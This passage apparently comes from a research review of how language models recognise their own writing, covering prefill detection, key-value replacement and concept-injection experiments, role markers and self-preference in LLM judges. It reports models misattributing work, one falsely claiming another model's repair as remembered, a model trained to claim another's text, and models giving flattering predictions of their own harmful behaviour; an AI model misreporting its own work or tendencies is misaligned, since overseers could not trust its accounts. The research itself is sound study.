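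Models also made consistent mistakes when they had to match code to a named author. GPT-5.3-Codex compared pairs of solutions, one by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and had to pick the one by Opus. It was right 7.8% of the time. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so the judge evidently could tell the two styles apart but swapped the names. Opus almost never wrote docstrings in this test, while Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them in 98% of its solutions. The judge may have attributed Haiku's habit to Opus. It may also have assigned the more polished code to whichever model it considered stronger.

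*AwarenessBench* (2026) tests separately whether a model can recognize its own style and whether it can tell two styles apart. The model reads one text by each of two unnamed authors and has to pick which author is itself. It then has to match two new texts to the same authors. A model that can tell the styles apart but can't recognize its own could fail the first task and still match the new texts correctly.

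The prompt can also reveal the answer. In an early version of the code study, the prompt listed the authors' names in the same order as their solutions, and most judges scored between 86% and 99% at naming the author. After the researchers randomised the order of the names, scores fell to between 7.8% and 81.6%.

### Judging poems as human or AI

*Who Wrote This Line?* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) asked four models whether classical Chinese poems were by a human or an AI. A model that recognised its own poems should have labelled them as AI, even though it wasn't asked whether it wrote them. Doubao Seed-1.6, a Chinese model, labelled 16.1% of its own poems and 37.3% of GPT-4.1's as AI. GPT-4.1 labelled fewer than 7% of each of the four models' poems as AI, including its own.

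A typical poem had only about 60 characters and followed strict rules for rhyme, tone and line length, which leave little room for a model's habits to show. But a classifier fine-tuned on such poems reached an AUROC of 95%, so some evidence remained.

More text helped some of the models, but it also changed how readily they answered "AI". The table shows how often each model gave this answer for a single poem and for a group of six.

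| Model | One AI poem | One human poem | Six AI poems | Six human poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.8% | 39.0% | 74.5% | 73.4% |
| Doubao Seed-1.6 | 22.1% | 33.9% | 49.4% | 27.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 16.1% | 24.2% | 42.8% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.1% | 16.4% | 92.5% | 93.7% |

For single poems, all four models called human poems AI-written more often than they did AI poems. With six poems, Doubao and Kimi began to tell the two apart, but GPT-4.1 called almost everything AI-written. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 70% only because models wrote most of the poems in the test.

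A larger study of ordinary prose also found that models have no general advantage in judging their own text. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, had 15 models judge whether texts were written by a human or a machine, using texts by people and by the same 15 models. Some models were slightly better on their own texts and others slightly worse. The age of the judging model mattered far more. Models from 2023 and early 2024 had an average F1 of 22.8%, compared with 93.1% for those from 2026.

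### Identifying authors and finding edits

*Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, described earlier for its trained classifier, also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 without training it for the task. Claude was given political analyses that four models had written under the same role instructions, and was asked to choose the author from a list. Averaged over the four authors, it recognised 70.4% of the texts, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and its F1 was 70.5%.

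Claude recognised 96.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's texts, 79.1% of its own, 62.2% of GPT-5.2's and 43.6% of Mistral Large's. The paper suggests that self-recognition may help explain why Claude did better than Llama-3.3-70B, which was close to chance on a small sample. But Claude recognised Gemini's texts more often than its own, so good general knowledge of how models write could explain the whole result.

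The texts may also have contained unusually obvious cues. Earlier work on the same system found that GPT-5.2 often used the phrase "not verifiable as stated" and that Gemini models sometimes mentioned their training by Google. When the prompt included 40 labelled examples, Claude's accuracy rose to 99.6%, evidently because the examples showed which cues went with which author.

Models can also find changes in their own stories. *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, by Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, tested this with six models and 36,000 stories. One model wrote a story, the same model or another one rewrote part of it, and the first model had to identify the rewritten part. Accuracy was consistently above chance but varied widely between pairs of models. It was lower for longer stories, and changes near the beginning or end were the hardest to find.

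This task is easier in one respect than judging a whole text, because the unchanged part of the story shows the author's style and the model only has to find the passage that doesn't fit. A reader who had written neither part might do equally well, so a test of self-recognition would need to give the same stories to a third model. The effect of length may also arise simply because a longer story contains more passages that could have changed.

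### Why the results differ

These studies used different models, so their scores alone can't show which part of the design matters most. St. Amand and colleagues changed one condition at a time, testing 13 to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code.

How accurately models recognized their own text depended heavily on the strength of the other author, measured by Arena ratings, which come from people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers. Models were nearly always right when the other author was much weaker and did worse than chance when it was stronger. A study can therefore report success or failure for the same model depending on which other authors it includes.

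In paired tests, a model's accuracy at recognizing its own text also correlated with how often it rated that text as better. Depending on the kind of text, one measure accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in the other.

Quality may not explain everything, though. When St. Amand and colleagues estimated accuracy in paired tests against an author with the same rating, 21 of 23 model configurations were above 50%, 17 of them clearly. The models could be recognizing their own writing. But the ratings came from human voters, and a model that prefers its own style could also score above chance by choosing the text it finds better.

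Models scored higher on pairs of texts than on single texts, probably because differences in length or quality show only in a comparison. They also scored higher when the texts appeared in a user's message than as the model's own earlier turns. With single texts in earlier turns, every model's estimated accuracy against an equally rated author was within five percentage points of chance.

The number of candidates affects how a score should be read. To compare lists of different lengths, Davidson and colleagues assumed that a model gives every answer a random score and picks the highest. Scores for other models' answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score for its own answer has mean $X$ instead. With two answers, the model is right with probability

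$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{X}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. An accuracy of 70% corresponds to an $X$ of about 0.74. The same $X$ gives an accuracy of about 41% with five answers, so a model that scores 41% on a list of five may be as good as one that scores 70% on pairs.

Which models are on the list also matters. The four candidates in the political study came from four different companies, while the ten in Bai and colleagues' test included three GPT models, which are probably harder to tell apart. But the strongest models in Desai and colleagues' tests recognised text by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google almost without error even without a list.

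Newer models probably account for part of that success. Three models judged whether a person or an AI had written each document in the same set of 860, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy. GPT-4o from 2024 reached 55%, GPT-5.2 from 2025 reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. The poor results of 2024 and 2025 may therefore understate what current models can do.

Identifying the company whose model wrote a text is easier for a model than recognising its own writing. Fable 5.2 rarely named the exact version, so it might attribute a text to Anthropic without being able to distinguish its own writing from an older Claude model's. Desai and colleagues found that models usually mistook the writing of Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's, so a Claude model that identified every text in Anthropic's style as its own would also misidentify much of Kimi K3's writing.

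When St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three models to recognise their own text in one test arrangement, accuracy generally rose in the other arrangements too. The models also became more likely to judge their own text as better, by a median of 25 percentage points in paired tests. The training therefore strengthened the link between authorship and judged quality, which already made the untrained models' answers hard to interpret.

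## How models notice text inserted into their own replies

A model has more to go on when judging text inserted into its own reply than when judging a pasted essay, because it can compare the text with the activations it computed while reading the request. These activations stay available because of how a model's attention works. At each layer, the model stores two vectors for every token, a key $k$ and a value $v$. When it processes a later token $t$, it compares that token's query vector $q_t$ with the stored keys and adds up the values:

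$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad \alpha_{ts} \propto e^{q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and the weights $\alpha_{ts}$ sum to one. A token contributes more when its key matches the query better. To test what the model's verdict about its own reply depends on, a researcher can overwrite the stored keys and values of some tokens and leave the rest unchanged.

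### Replacing the stored request

To test whether Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could report a prefill, Asvin G. and Lindsey again started its replies to open requests, such as "Think of a food", with words such as "Haggis is". They told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply, and asked it to answer the request, look for signs of a prefill and end with a verdict. They paired each open request with a specific one of the same length, such as "Describe haggis".

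Short prefills reliably led the model to the verdict "prefilled" for only five of the eight topics (food, sport, chemical elements, art forms and technology), with probabilities between 56% and 99%.

For these five topics, the researchers replaced the stored keys and values for the open request with those from the specific request. "Haggis is" now matched the stored request. The probability of "prefilled" fell to 16% for chemical elements and below 1% for the other four topics.

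The researchers could also make the model report a prefill that had never happened. When the model chose its own food, it correctly reported that nobody had prefilled the reply, but after they replaced the stored request with the one about haggis, it reported a prefill. For all eight topics, the replacement worked from at least one point in the reply, but it worked for only five when applied from the first token. Trying several points gives each topic several chances to succeed, so eight out of eight probably overstates how reliable the effect is.

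The replacement could change the verdict even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began to analyse the answer. The activations for the answer itself were unchanged, so the model seems to compare its answer with the stored request only when it has to give a verdict.

It is less clear that the stored request contains a plan, because the stored vectors also represent what the user asked. After the replacement, the model has a request about haggis followed by an answer about pizza, for example, and it could notice that mismatch without any record of what it had intended to write. The unaltered case is better evidence for a plan, because haggis is a reasonable answer to "Think of a food" and the model still flagged it. But the model might have worked out without a stored plan that it wouldn't have chosen haggis.

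The model's explanations are a poor guide to how it reaches its verdict. The instructions listed unnatural phrasing, sudden changes of style and a voice unlike its own as signs to look for, and didn't mention the topic. In one example about colours, the model justified the verdict "prefilled" by calling the first sentence more poetic than its usual tone. But the replacement test shows that the match between request and answer can decide the verdict.

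### Separate routes for stated and implicit recognition

The verdict might have used the same representation of surprise that influences the model's entropy, but two results suggest otherwise.

One is that the replacement changed the verdict even though it came late. If "Haggis" surprised the model when it read the prefill, any record of that surprise in the reply's activations was still there.

The other result is a direct test. At each layer, Asvin G. and Lindsey computed the output of attention with the original request and again with the replacement. They split the difference, $\Delta$, into two parts:

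$$\Delta = P\Delta + (I-P)\Delta$$

$P$ keeps the part of a vector that lies along the directions that track entropy and surprise, and $I-P$ keeps the rest. Adding only the $P$ part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the $I-P$ part reproduced the full effect of the replacement.

In this test, then, stated recognition uses a different mechanism from implicit recognition. The test can't rule out that the model represents surprise outside the directions the researchers found. The result differs from that of G.'s steering experiment on pasted summaries, possibly because the model judges prefills and pasted texts differently.

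### Injected concepts and inserted words

Changing the stored request changes both the question and any plan. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (January 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested nine of the company's Claude models, keeping the words of the conversation fixed and changing only the activations.

He first tested whether a model could report a change to its activations. To represent a concept such as "dust", he recorded the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the resulting vector to its activations, and asked whether it noticed one. He counted a response as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identified the concept correctly.

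Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. None of the standard models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. The vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain its successes.

In one failed trial, the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm. The injected concept had evidently affected its words without leading to a correct report. The result depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the concept.

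The second experiment bears more directly on authorship. Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its reply. He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually said it was an accident. But when he added the vector for "bread" to the activations for the sentence, before the inserted reply, Opus 4.1 more often claimed it had meant to say the word. It also invented reasons for having thought of it.

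Several controls support the idea that the model was checking the word against its earlier activations:

- Vectors for unrelated words didn't have the same effect.
- Adding the matching vector after the inserted word, while the model read the follow-up question, didn't work either.
- Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, to make sure that the vector hadn't simply overwritten it.

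This is better evidence of a stored intention than the Llama test, because the request stayed the same, but it is not conclusive. A vector for "bread" could make the sentence seem to be about bread, and the word would then be a reasonable association even if the model had not planned to say it.

Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drop in how often they called the word an accident, and many of the other models showed smaller ones. Each model's figure is its largest drop across all the layers and strengths tried, so some of the smaller drops could be due to chance. For Opus 4.1, the most effective layer was slightly over halfway through the network, while the model detected injected thoughts best about two thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities use different mechanisms. He also stresses that such abilities are unreliable, that he used only a few prompts, and that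 models never encounter injected vectors in normal use.

### Style and preference as cues

These experiments concern a model's earlier activations, but an inserted passage can also differ from the model's own writing in style or opinion. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues measured these two cues separately in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked models to make harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings.

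They then inserted text into the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn. After the model continued, they asked it whether it had written all of its earlier text. They also recorded whether its final choice differed from the position in the inserted text.

Claude Opus 4.5 never disowned a reply that was entirely its own, but it flagged only 9% to 35% of the insertions that argued against its usual choice. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on unaltered replies and on insertions, was therefore between 55% and 68%.

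Opus had written these insertions itself, after being told to argue for a given side. To vary style, the researchers had other models reword them without changing the argument. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds of flagging the text and of departing from its position. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 4.7 would raise a 10% chance to about 34%.

| Model | Flagging: another model's wording | Flagging: opposed preference | Departing: another model's wording | Departing: opposed preference |
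|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

Style mainly affected whether the Claude models flagged the text, while preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. A second analysis, which the researchers prefer, found that style had almost no effect on whether Opus returned to its usual answer. By contrast, rewording had no effect on how often Gemini 3 Flash flagged text.

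The large effect of preference on the final answer isn't evidence that the model recognized the inserted text. A model that ignored the insertion and always gave its usual answer would also show a large effect, because it would depart from the inserted text exactly when that text opposed its preference. Opus often returned to its usual choice without flagging anything.

Even when Opus wrote the inserted text itself, much of what it detected was apparently text that differed from its usual style. Wang and colleagues gave Opus five of its genuine answers to imitate when it wrote the opposing text. The share of insertions it later flagged fell from 34% to 6% in reasoning, from 35% to 0% at the start of an answer, and from 9% to 0% in an earlier turn.

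Some models ignored even extreme changes of style. When the researchers rewrote the insertions in pirate dialect, Opus flagged 93% of them and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost none. DeepSeek surely had enough evidence to tell pirate dialect from its usual prose, so its answers show that it didn't use that evidence to judge authorship.

The researchers also examined the reasons Opus gave when allowed to explain its verdict. For text inserted into its reasoning, Opus mentioned an odd structure in 97% of its explanations, mostly the visible tag that opened the reasoning. But the study's examples of genuine replies in that condition contain the same tag. For inserted openings, Opus mentioned an unfamiliar voice in 77% of its explanations and claims it wouldn't make, such as having a favourite snack, in 57%.

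### Success and hidden formatting as false cues

Longer transcripts contain cues that have little to do with who wrote them. Wang and colleagues tested whether six models could tell their own transcripts of programming tasks and conversations from those by others. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on programming and 52% on conversations, while GPT-5.2 had 41% and 74%.

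Part of the difference may come from how well the work turned out. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim programming work as their own when it had succeeded. In one case, Gemini claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said, "I remember the whole thinking process." If a model's own attempts succeed more often than other models' do, this bias alone will make it appear to recognise its own work.

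The testing software introduced another false cue. When it reloaded saved conversations, it sometimes added a hidden tag with an encoded identifier to messages by GPT-5.2. The researchers didn't see the tag in the transcripts they viewed, but the tested model received it. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. Removing them lowered its attribution rate, apparently the share of messages it disowned, from 34% to 10% on ordinary chats. On programming tasks, the rate rose by about nine points, but with only 47 transcripts in each condition, this could easily be chance.

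A passage can also stand out because it doesn't fit the conversation around it. In another test, 14 models had to distinguish original assistant turns in existing conversations from replacements. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 80%. It hadn't written the original turns, so a model can notice an insertion without recognising its own text.

### Knowing one's role and knowing one's style

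A model could also answer questions about authorship by checking which role the conversation assigns to a message. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 25 open models. They wrote 150 short descriptions and placed each one in an assistant message, a user message or a system message (where developers normally put instructions). They then asked, "Who wrote the message before this question?" The wording was identical in all three cases, so a model could tell them apart only by the role markers.

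A model counted as recognising its messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either of the other two kinds. Seven of the 25 models met this standard. The clearest case without written reasoning was Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which gave "you" a probability of 77% for assistant messages and at most 7% for the others. Results also changed when the message answered a user's request instead of opening the conversation. Five of 17 models passed this version, including Gemma-4-31B, which had failed the first.

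This tests knowledge of roles, because the researchers had written every message. "You" was correct according to the roles in the conversation but wrong about who had written the words. The table shows when knowing the roles and knowing who wrote the text lead to different answers to "Did you write this?"

| Position of the text | Actual author | Answer based on role | Answer based on authorship |
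|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's turn | The model | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant's turn | Someone else | Yes | No |
| User's message | The model | No | Yes |
| User's message | Someone else | No | No |

Prefill tests vary who wrote the text in the assistant's turn, so knowing the role doesn't help. Recognising style doesn't help in the test by Li and colleagues, which changed the role and kept the author fixed. A model that answered "not me" because an assistant message wasn't in its own style would do well in a prefill test but fail theirs.

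They also looked for an internal mark of the assistant role. For the same text in each pair of roles, they measured the distance $D$ between the model's activations and calculated

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU}+D_{AS})/2}$$

where $A$, $U$ and $S$ stand for assistant, user and system. A low value means that the user and system versions are close together and the assistant version is far from both. They calculated the same ratio for the other two roles, and counted a layer as carrying the mark if the assistant's ratio was the lowest for at least 80% of the texts they had set aside for testing. Thirteen models had such a layer beyond the first third of the network, and all seven that recognised their messages were among them. If the two properties were unrelated, this would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. That calculation treats the models as independent, although several come from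 the same developers.

The other six models had the mark but didn't use it to answer the question. To test whether the successful models used it, the researchers edited eight directions at each layer in six of those models. Giving assistant messages the values of user messages reduced the rate of "you" answers to 7% or less in all six. The reverse edit made all six claim user messages as their own more often, though it closed only 9% of the gap in GLM-5.3-Flash. The models could still report the last number in the message at least 93% of the time.

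The same directions also affected a task that didn't include a question about authorship. In a number-guessing game, the writer of a message announced that they had chosen the secret number. The model was supposed to wait for a guess if the message was in the assistant's turn and make a guess if it was in the user's turn. Four of the six models could follow this rule. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, giving the assistant message the user's values made the model guess in every game where it should have waited. In the other models, the edits changed some games or none, depending on the instructions and the direction of the edit.

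Some of this role knowledge depends on small formatting details. Qwen3.8-27B's usual format adds an empty reasoning block to earlier assistant messages. When Li and colleagues removed it, the probability of "you" for those messages fell from 79% to 10%, although they still had the label "assistant". Without the block, the model still claimed 63% of them as its own when it reasoned before answering. The two gpt-oss models depended less on such additions. When the researchers hid the extra tokens that mark assistant messages, the smaller model's rate of "you" fell from 77% to 61%, and the larger one's from 97% to 94%.

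## Why detectable cues do not become correct answers

Classifiers, probes and perplexity can often identify the model that wrote a text, even when that model does little better than chance if asked whether the text is its own. Part of this gap comes from an uneven comparison, because researchers train a classifier on thousands of similar texts labeled by author before testing it. The best-supported explanation for the rest is that models asked about authorship judge something else, mainly how good the text is.

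### Whether the comparison is fair

Sun and colleagues' classifier learned from 10,000 labelled texts per model and chose from a closed list of candidates. When a user asks a model "Did you write this?", the model normally gets one text, with no examples and no list. Its training may never have included correctly labelled samples of its own writing alongside another model's. The classifier also did poorly when it had only 10 training samples.

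St. Amand and colleagues deliberately gave their models no examples. A model that sees examples can succeed by matching patterns in the prompt, which wouldn't show what training taught it about its own writing. Leaving them out makes sense for a study of self-knowledge, but it makes the scores hard to compare with a classifier's.

*AwarenessBench* comes closer to a fair test because it gives the model one example pair, consisting of a human-written text and the model's own continuation of that text's first 128 characters. When the task is to match two new texts to the same two authors, rather than to identify which author is itself, the model has one labelled example of each author and needs no knowledge of itself.

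The other author is always human, though, so a model can pass by recognising machine writing in general. The benchmark also reports a single score for self-recognition, which hides any difference between the two tasks. Of the 18 models tested, only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 50% on all 15 abilities. Guessing between two authors would score 50% on average, so this result shows only that the model did better than chance at self-recognition.

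A matched comparison would have to meet several conditions:

- The classifier and the model read the same texts and know the same list of possible authors.
- Both get the same number of labelled examples, from none to several thousand.
- The researchers score the model's probability of "yes" with AUROC, so that reluctance to claim texts doesn't look like ignorance.
- Another model of similar ability does the same task. If it does equally well, the author has no advantage in recognising its own writing.

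No published study appears to do all of this, but some results suggest that labels close much of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attributed political analyses to their authors almost perfectly once its prompt included labelled examples, and fine-tuning made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 much better at recognising their own summaries.

Some cues can be used without labels, so missing labels can't fully explain the problem. Even with the fixed rule that lower perplexity means "mine", perplexity was usually a better guide to authorship than Llama3-8b's own answers. DeepSeek V3 could distinguish pirate dialect from its usual prose without training examples, yet it almost never denied writing replies that began in that dialect.

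### Judging quality instead of authorship

A model asked to pick its own text from a pair may pick the better one instead. To test this, St. Amand and colleagues collected answers to 250 prompts and asked models which text was their "original output". They also asked, in nearly identical prompts, which text had higher quality.

They then related each model's accuracy to the difference between its Arena rating, $R_{\text{model}}$, and that of the other author, $R_{\text{other}}$:

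$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha + \beta\,(R_{\text{model}} - R_{\text{other}})$$

The intercept $\alpha$ estimates accuracy against an author with the same rating, and the slope $\beta$ measures how much accuracy changes with the rating gap. The table gives the average intercept for each format, and the slope per 100 rating points.

| Format | Accuracy against an equally rated author | Change per 100 points |
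|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a user's message | 59.9% | 15 points |
| Single texts in a user's message | 54.0% | 6 points |
| Pairs as the model's earlier turns | 59.8% | 9 points |
| Single texts as the model's earlier turns | 51.6% | 5 points |

When a pair of texts appears in a user's message, the average model would correctly identify its own text about 75% of the time against an author rated 100 points lower, and about 45% of the time against one rated 100 points higher. Its ability to recognise its own text would seem to disappear, even though only the other author had changed.

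The slopes look much flatter for single texts than for pairs, but about half of that difference comes from the scoring. The choice of other author can change only half of a balanced accuracy score, the half based on other authors' texts. When the single-text slopes are doubled to correct for this, the rating gap has a similar effect for pairs and single texts.

A correlation between recognition and preference could also mean that models prefer texts because they recognise them as their own. But this can't explain scores below chance against stronger authors, because such a model would still pick its own text. A model would be expected to score below chance if it picked the better text and the other author had usually written it.

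Stronger models also seemed better at recognising their own writing, but much of this apparent skill came from being compared with weaker models. Depending on the kind of text, the correlation between a model's rating and its accuracy on pairs was between 0.58 and 0.80. Among pairs of models within 20 rating points of each other, it was between 0.03 and 0.27. This smaller sample is less reliable, though, and a larger share of its pairs come from the same developer.

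Within one kind of text, the gap in quality ratings accounted for only 23% to 34% of the variation in each model's accuracy. St. Amand and colleagues also didn't control for length or correctness, so some of what looks like a judgement of quality could be a preference for longer answers.

### What fine-tuning adds

If models don't associate a style with themselves, a small amount of training might teach them to. St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned each of three models on answers to about 100 prompts per subject, half written by the model itself and half by another model. They then tested the models on formats and subjects absent from the training. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

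| Tested on | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3.0 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a user's message | +7 | +2 | +56 |
| Single texts in a user's message | +13 | −5 | +20 |
| Pairs as earlier turns | +7 | +7 | +50 |
| Single texts as earlier turns | +4 | 0 | +13 |
| Summaries | +32 | +7 | −17 |
| Code | 0 | −11 | +33 |
| Safety questions | +54 | +22 | −28 |
| Conversations | +15 | +30 | +18 |

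The paper's conclusion that the training transfers broadly is true mainly of the averages. Qwen gained a lot in every new format, while GPT-OSS gained almost nothing. But Qwen became worse at recognising its own summaries and safety answers after training on other subjects. Some of what the models learned must have been specific to the texts they trained on.

The researchers also trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's text as its own. This false claim also transferred to new formats, and it transferred better than GPT-OSS's true claims had in single texts and pairs in a user's message. When GPT-OSS then ranked several models' answers to 805 instructions, it moved Qwen's answers up by an average of 1.14 places, compared with 0.76 places for its own answers after it was trained to recognise its own text.

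Fine-tuning can therefore train a model to label another model's style as its own. This suggests that models can detect differences in style well enough but can't reliably identify their own. The change in the rankings makes this interpretation less certain, because the training may also have taught the model to prefer the style it was trained to claim.

### Answering policies

Some models, such as GPT-5 in the study of Python code, never identify any text as their own. This fixed policy can hide an ability to tell texts apart. A model that must choose which of two texts it wrote cannot reject both, so comparing its scores on pairs and single texts gives a rough idea of how much the policy lowers its score on single texts.

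In the scoring model described earlier, a model whose own texts score $X$ higher on average is right about pairs with probability $\Phi(X/\sqrt{2})$. The best cut-off for single texts is halfway between the two averages, which gives a balanced accuracy of $\Phi(X/2)$. The table applies these formulas to St. Amand and colleagues' estimates against equally rated authors, for texts in a user's message.

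| Model | Pairs | Expected on single texts | Measured on single texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 71% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 68% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 66% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.0% | 59% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 52% | 60.1% |
| Average of 23 model settings | 59.9% | 57% | 54.0% |

On average, models scored about three points lower on single texts than their results on pairs predict. Qwen and Gemini fell short by 17 to 20 points, even though the prompt told them that half of the texts were their own. A poor cut-off would explain this. So would a tendency to pick the better text in each pair, if the model couldn't use quality the same way with only one text.

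GPT-4.1 did better on single texts than the calculation allows, so the assumptions don't hold for every model. Always denying or always claiming authorship also can't explain wrong answers about pairs.

### Generic knowledge of AI assistants

Models can also give constant answers when they describe other aspects of their behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models know how they behave. In one test, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed, across a range of school and university subjects. They then asked it to predict this rate for each subject. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% every time.

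The full study covered nine behavioural evaluations and nine models, three of which were also tested with reasoning switched on. For each evaluation, the researchers correlated the predicted rates with the measured rates. They also repeated the questions, asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself.

| Information given | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
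|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

More information made the predictions more accurate, but asking a model about itself did not. When the models saw the exact questions, a model's own prediction had a correlation of 0.24 with its behaviour, while the average of other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35. Averaging removes some random error, so this comparison favours the other models. In a fairer comparison, individual models' predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

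In some evaluations, models showed no consistent advantage in predicting themselves even though most of the measurable variation was specific to each model. Their poor self-knowledge therefore wasn't simply due to a lack of distinctive behaviour to predict. The three frontier models were not clearly better at this than the smaller ones. Asking a model about itself mainly made its answers more flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

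Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn from text about AI assistants, but that nothing in their training rewards them for tracking their own tendencies. They also argue that no single pass through the network represents a rate across many situations. If so, the same may be true of how often a model writes docstrings or uses em dashes, since these are also rates across many texts. Knowing them would help the model recognise its own work.

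Several results on authorship fit this account. GPT-5.3-Codex could tell Claude Opus's code from Gemini's but swapped the names. The models in Bai and colleagues' study attributed nearly all the texts to GPT or Claude.

G. found that Llama-3.1-70B distinguished its own summaries from human ones with about 90% accuracy. St. Amand and colleagues estimated its accuracy at 52.5% for single texts against equally rated models. The tasks differ, but a model that treats "mine" as meaning "written like an assistant" would show this pattern.

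Blandfort and Pawar didn't test authorship, so their evidence applies only by analogy. For a direct test, researchers could ask models to predict how often they use certain phrases or kinds of formatting, then compare the predictions with the models' actual writing and with other models' predictions.

### Likelihood under the default assistant

Another proposal is that a model does use the probabilities it computes, but compares them with a reference. G. had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarise 30 news articles in one sentence each, under 22 personas such as a librarian and a dragon. The model then read the summaries under each persona and as the default assistant, and answered "Me" or "Someone else" when asked who had written them.

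The same network wrote every summary, but which ones it claimed as its own depended on the persona it was using. As the default assistant, it gave the answer "Me" an average probability of 89% for the librarian's summaries and 5% for the pirate's. The network claimed each persona's summaries at the highest rate when it read them as that same persona, with an average of 78%.

Similarity between the two personas doesn't explain all the claims, because the claims weren't symmetric. As a pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 97%, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 30%.

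For personas unlike the default assistant, the best predictor of a claim was how much more certain the persona was than the assistant when reading the same text $x$:

$$\Delta H_A(x) = H_{\text{Asst}}(x) - H_e(x)$$

Here $H_e$ is the model's average entropy under the reading persona $e$, and $H_{\text{Asst}}$ is its average entropy as the assistant. G. replaced the assistant as the reference with each of the 22 other personas. The assistant remained among the three best references for seven of the eight most distinctive readers, but was one of the worst for personas close to it.

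G. suggests that the model performs something like a likelihood-ratio test, with the default assistant as the other possible author:

$$\Lambda(x) = \ln q_e(x) - \ln q_{\text{Asst}}(x)$$

where $q_e(x)$ and $q_{\text{Asst}}(x)$ are the probabilities of the text under the persona and the assistant. A positive value favours the persona. The assistant would serve as the reference because post-training makes it the default from which every persona departs.

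This could explain why claims of authorship can be almost unrelated to perplexity even if the model uses likelihood. Suppose a pirate's plain sentence has an average surprise of 1.0 nat per token under the pirate persona and 1.6 under the assistant, and his sentence full of unusual names has 2.0 and 2.6. The second sentence has a much higher perplexity, but both favour the pirate by 0.6 nats per token. A famous passage might have a surprise of 0.1 under both personas, which is no evidence for either author. That would fit G.'s finding that Llama denies writing famous passages although it predicts them very confidently.

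But the weak relationship with perplexity comes from tests of the default assistant, where the proposed ratio compares the assistant with itself and is always zero. G. tried the base model as another reference for readers close to the assistant, and it ranked between 11th and 19th among the candidates. So the proposal doesn't yet explain how a model answers an ordinary user.

For the assistant, claims did correlate at −0.81 with the difference between the assistant's entropy and the entropy of the persona that wrote the text. But calculating this difference requires knowing which persona wrote the text.

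The proposal is also about a likelihood ratio, which depends on the token that actually came next, but the main analysis uses entropy, which does not. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model. When G. used the findings to predict claims for personas left out of the analysis, the predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual claims. G. calls the likelihood-ratio account speculative, and nobody seems to have calculated the ratio for the smaller Llama model that showed the weak link with perplexity.

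### Familiar text and self-preference

A cue can affect what a model does without leading it to state correctly who wrote a text. The clearest examples come from models that judge other models' answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) used conversations in which people had chosen the better of two anonymous answers. They gave eight models the same pairs and compared the models' choices with the human ones.

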